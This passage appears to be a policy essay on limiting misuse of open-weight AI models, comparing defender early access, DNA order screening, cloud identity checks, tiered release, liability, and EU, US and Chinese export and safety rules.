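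Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. This is good evidence that early access helps developers remove flaws, but weaker evidence that it prevents attacks, since GLM-5.3 later found another way into Firefox. Early access mainly counters faster change, and it pushes attackers towards software whose developers did not have early access.

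The choice of who gets access therefore matters. Anthropic and OpenAI used to make it themselves. In July 2026 the US government began deciding which organisations could use the newest closed models, according to two unnamed people cited in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That week the White House and companies launched a clearinghouse to deal with software flaws. A government may be more willing than a company to include hospitals and water suppliers, which are not valuable customers, but it may leave out foreigners who maintain software that Americans use. Conner notes that it is unclear whether the administration's testing framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

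### Screening DNA orders

A company that makes DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. An article in Transformer recommends stricter screening as AI makes expert knowledge easier to obtain.

Screening DNA orders counters the risk from wider access, and it works equally well whether the newcomer used an open model, a closed model or a textbook. It does little to stop a state that can make its own DNA.

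There is little direct evidence that screening prevents attacks, partly because so few people attempt them. The largest laboratory trial doesn't test this, because the researchers gave the novices their materials. Much probably depends on how many suppliers take part. If nine in ten screen their orders, they will stop most careless attackers, but a determined attacker only needs to find one supplier that doesn't. Voluntary screening by most of the industry may therefore protect people much less than a legal duty on every supplier. If only one country imposed that duty, attackers could turn to suppliers abroad.

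### Hosts and cloud companies

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies that provide access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. They do different jobs, so they see different things.

| Company | What it can see | What the law could require | Where an attacker could go instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site that distributes weights | Files, descriptions and uploaders | Removing models made for abuse | Another site or a private copy |
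| Company that runs models for customers | Requests and answers | Watching for attacks and closing accounts | A rented or private machine |
| Cloud company that rents out chips | Customers' details and how much hardware they use, but usually not their requests | Checking who rents many chips | A careless provider, or a smaller model at home |

Companies that host open models could do more to prevent misuse. None of the commercial providers that Epoch AI used for its Firefox attacks refused or blocked the work. A legal duty would have given them a reason to watch for such activity. But it can be hard to distinguish an attack from authorised testing, and many criminals would stop using hosted services. Offenders who generate child sexual abuse material already avoid these services because they fear the records that providers keep.

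Driving attackers away is still useful if they have no convenient alternative. According to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), running the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Most people who want to run one privately would have to rent the chips. Identity checks on large rentals would therefore make these models harder for inexperienced attackers to use, though a criminal who routinely buys stolen accounts might get past the checks. The checks would also intrude less on honest customers' privacy than monitoring their requests would. For example, a hospital that rents chips to process medical records could prove its identity without revealing the records.

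Cloud checks would hardly affect sexual imagery, because image models run on home computers. Sites can do more by refusing to distribute models made to depict real people. Civitai's ban on such models left existing copies in circulation, but a teenager looking for one had to search elsewhere.

### Police and the courts

Police can arrest an offender without knowing which model that person used. Arrests work best against amplification, where a few people do much of the harm. They may also work against people who supply tools to others. On Civitai, one account had uploaded nearly 3% of the models tagged "Celebrity", so stopping that person would have noticeably reduced the number of new ones.

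Wider access makes arrests less effective because the harm is spread across many people who each cause a little of it. The arrests of teenagers over sexual deepfakes in South Korea show that police could identify many offenders, but not that the arrests deterred others. For offences like these, removing the images quickly may help more. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Offenders can respond by moving to private groups and encrypted networks, where victims may never find the images.

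### Tiers, thresholds and liability

All these measures deal with models that are already public. Governments and developers could also change how future models come out.

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered openness, in which a developer opens a model only as far as evidence of its safety justifies. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a model crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already work this way. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without downloading the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

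A sandbox is safer than a verified download because one careless or dishonest researcher can leak a downloaded model. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked even though Meta had restricted downloads. But a sandbox is less useful to a bank that wants to check confidential code on its own machines.

Somebody also has to decide which tier each model belongs in. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop common thresholds and tests, because one company can now publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, an open model, did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks reported that July. Those benchmarks did not measure the same dangers, so R1 was not necessarily as risky, but nobody had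 to determine whether it was before people could download it.

A stricter policy would ban open release above a certain level of ability. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) describe a proposal by the Chinese scholar Huang Li for a list of models that nobody may release openly. The list would include models whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems. The biological rule would affect few ordinary users. The rule on software flaws would probably have blocked GLM-5.3, which would have slowed attackers but also deprived volunteer projects of a tool for finding flaws in their own software.

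Liability would make a developer pay for harm that it should have foreseen and prevented. No official would have to approve each release, and a developer that tested carefully would have a better defence in court. However, private use of a model leaves little evidence. Suppose a release causes $20 million of damage, but victims can trace only 5% of it to the model. The developer would expect to pay $1 million, so a release that earned it $2 million would still be profitable. Victims may also struggle to collect from a foreign company, and no company could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

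The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data caused by a defect. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption would usually protect a hobbyist who publishes weights, but it might not protect a company that does so to attract customers. Courts have yet to decide whether a model is defective because a criminal can remove its refusals.

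| Policy | Main effect countered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered openness | Wider access and faster change | One leak can make a restricted model public |
| Ban above a threshold | Faster change | Defenders lose the model too |
| Liability | Any foreseeable misuse | Victims can seldom trace the harm |

### European law

The EU's AI Act applies to open and closed models, including foreign ones that companies offer in the EU. Developers of free and open-source general-purpose models do not have to prepare some of the technical documents that the Act requires of other developers. They must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

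The documentation exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that level. The developer must then test the model, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer that publishes the weights still has these duties, although protection against theft achieves little once anyone can download the model.

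The computing threshold is easy to check but is a poor guide to misuse risk. At the chip speed assumed earlier for fine-tuning, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took roughly 2.6 × 10^24 operations to train, about a quarter of the threshold. A newer model trained with the same computing power could be much more dangerous if its developer had better methods or data. The Commission can designate such a model, but only once it has recognised the danger.

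A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues report that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their availability in the EU and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give developers a strong reason to test before releasing a model.

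### American law

Cheung and Wang write that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The government rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

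In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two closed models, telling Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations notes that the government later removed the controls. The episode shows how a rule meant to keep a model from adversaries can also take it away from defenders. At about the same time, Z.ai and Moonshot AI were publishing strong models that anyone could download.

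The US government has not banned Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a response that includes limits on government purchases and support for domestic competitors. Officials have also discussed making companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. These measures may reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese technology, but disclosure rules would not reveal which models criminals use, because criminals would not comply.

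A stricter law might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

### Chinese law

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues say the rules focus mainly on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It would also prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data,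 according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

China's draft AI export controls would cover models that contain restricted technology when companies deploy them abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not affect models like GLM-5.3. Public consultation closed on 15 November and the final rules were still pending, but companies had to register some transfers from the day the draft appeared.

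China's draft exempts hosted services, while the American order in June restricted them but not published weights. The Chinese approach makes more sense as a way to limit misuse, because a company that runs a service can still monitor it, ban users or shut it down.

The draft may be a step towards stricter control of open weights. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier system that Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested in May at a meeting convened by China's highest court. Developers would register basic models with the government. Advanced models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would generally keep technology vital to national security closed. In August the system was still a proposal among scholars, though Chinese state media had begun explaining it to the public.

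### Why export controls have to come before publication

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once they publish the weights. Export licensing requires permission before a controlled item crosses a border. Tech Policy Press points out that nobody can practically contain a model's spread after publication. If an American company publishes weights and a user in France copies them to a server in Brazil, later users can download them from there without dealing with the company.

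Governments have more influence before a model's weights are published. They can restrict the chips that developers need for training, or require a licence for publication. Developers of closed models can also make distillation harder, so that rivals learn less from their models. Zhou reports that Anthropic added such protections in October after accusing others of trying to copy Claude's abilities on an industrial scale.

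Chip controls are meant to lengthen the capability lag, which gives defenders more time. AsiaOne reports that the controls have helped keep American companies in the lead, but that Chinese rivals are finding ways around them. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Yet the best open models, most of them Chinese, were only four to seven months behind in cyber skills. The chip shortage has evidently not produced a two-year lag in the skills attackers can use.

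Controls at publication would be more direct, but an article in Just Security argues that they would require developers to check who their users were, which would destroy the core of open access. Export controls would also do little about domestic misuse, since an American can use an American model for fraud without exporting it.

### Whether one country should act alone

More than 200 organisations have signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter against restrictions. The letter concedes that developers lose control of published weights, but argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that premature restrictions would push innovation overseas. It adds that closed models create single points of failure, because attackers can breach them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. Many signatories sell services built on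 open models, so they have an interest in keeping those models available. Others, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell protection against cyberattacks and know what defenders need.

Some writers think it is already too late to limit cyber abilities. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees that governments can no longer keep powerful attack tools away from malicious users, and reads the Five Eyes' warning in June as an admission of this. On this view, organisations should focus on preparing for attacks.

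Some supporters of tighter rules would still allow open models. Anthropic calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". It wants compulsory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, according to *Anthropic's position on open-weights models (2026)*, a summary of the company's statement. Tech Policy Press has published an argument that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should have the same duties to reduce risk as everyone else. Such duties would still prevent the release of a model that failed its tests, so supporters and opponents of tighter rules disagree about what to do when a rival is willing to publish a similar model.

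The benefit of withholding a model lasts until somebody else publishes an equally good one. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3's weights in August, attackers would have had to wait almost three months, until Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November. If defenders fix half of the remaining exposed systems every three months, as in the earlier example, they could have fixed nearly half of them in that time. One company's decision would thus have helped substantially, provided that defenders had a comparable model. An American ban on domestic open weights would have achieved almost nothing in the same period, because the strongest open models were Chinese.

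Coordination would lengthen the delay. If Moonshot AI had also held back, attackers would have had to wait for a third developer. Only a few companies can build such models, and several of the best open ones come from China, so an agreement between these companies and two governments could have a large effect. Webster thinks Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and notes that Chinese models lag behind American ones, which gives officials some warning. If a new ability causes a disaster, it will probably appear in an American model first, and China could then block the open version.

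There are reasons to doubt that it would. Cheung and Wang explain that open release helps China make up for its chip shortage, improve its domestic chips and spread its technical standards abroad. Webster expects officials to intervene only when risks they cannot reduce outweigh these benefits. Officials might respond to a biological danger by removing knowledge from training data instead of banning open release. China and the United States set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September, but neither is an agreement to withhold weights.

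Coordination is most plausible for biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten both countries and few legitimate users need the most dangerous knowledge. A shared rule against publishing models that clearly help partly trained people make such weapons would not affect most open models. Even a delay of some months would give governments time to get more DNA suppliers to screen orders. In cybersecurity, defenders need the same skills as attackers, so a long ban would harm legitimate users more than it would in biology. A short delay makes more sense if the people who maintain exposed systems can use the model in the meantime.

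Delaying a model's release would do much less to reduce abusive sexual imagery or fraud, because offenders already have adequate models. Bank payment checks and quick removal of the images can reduce those harms now, whatever models other countries release.
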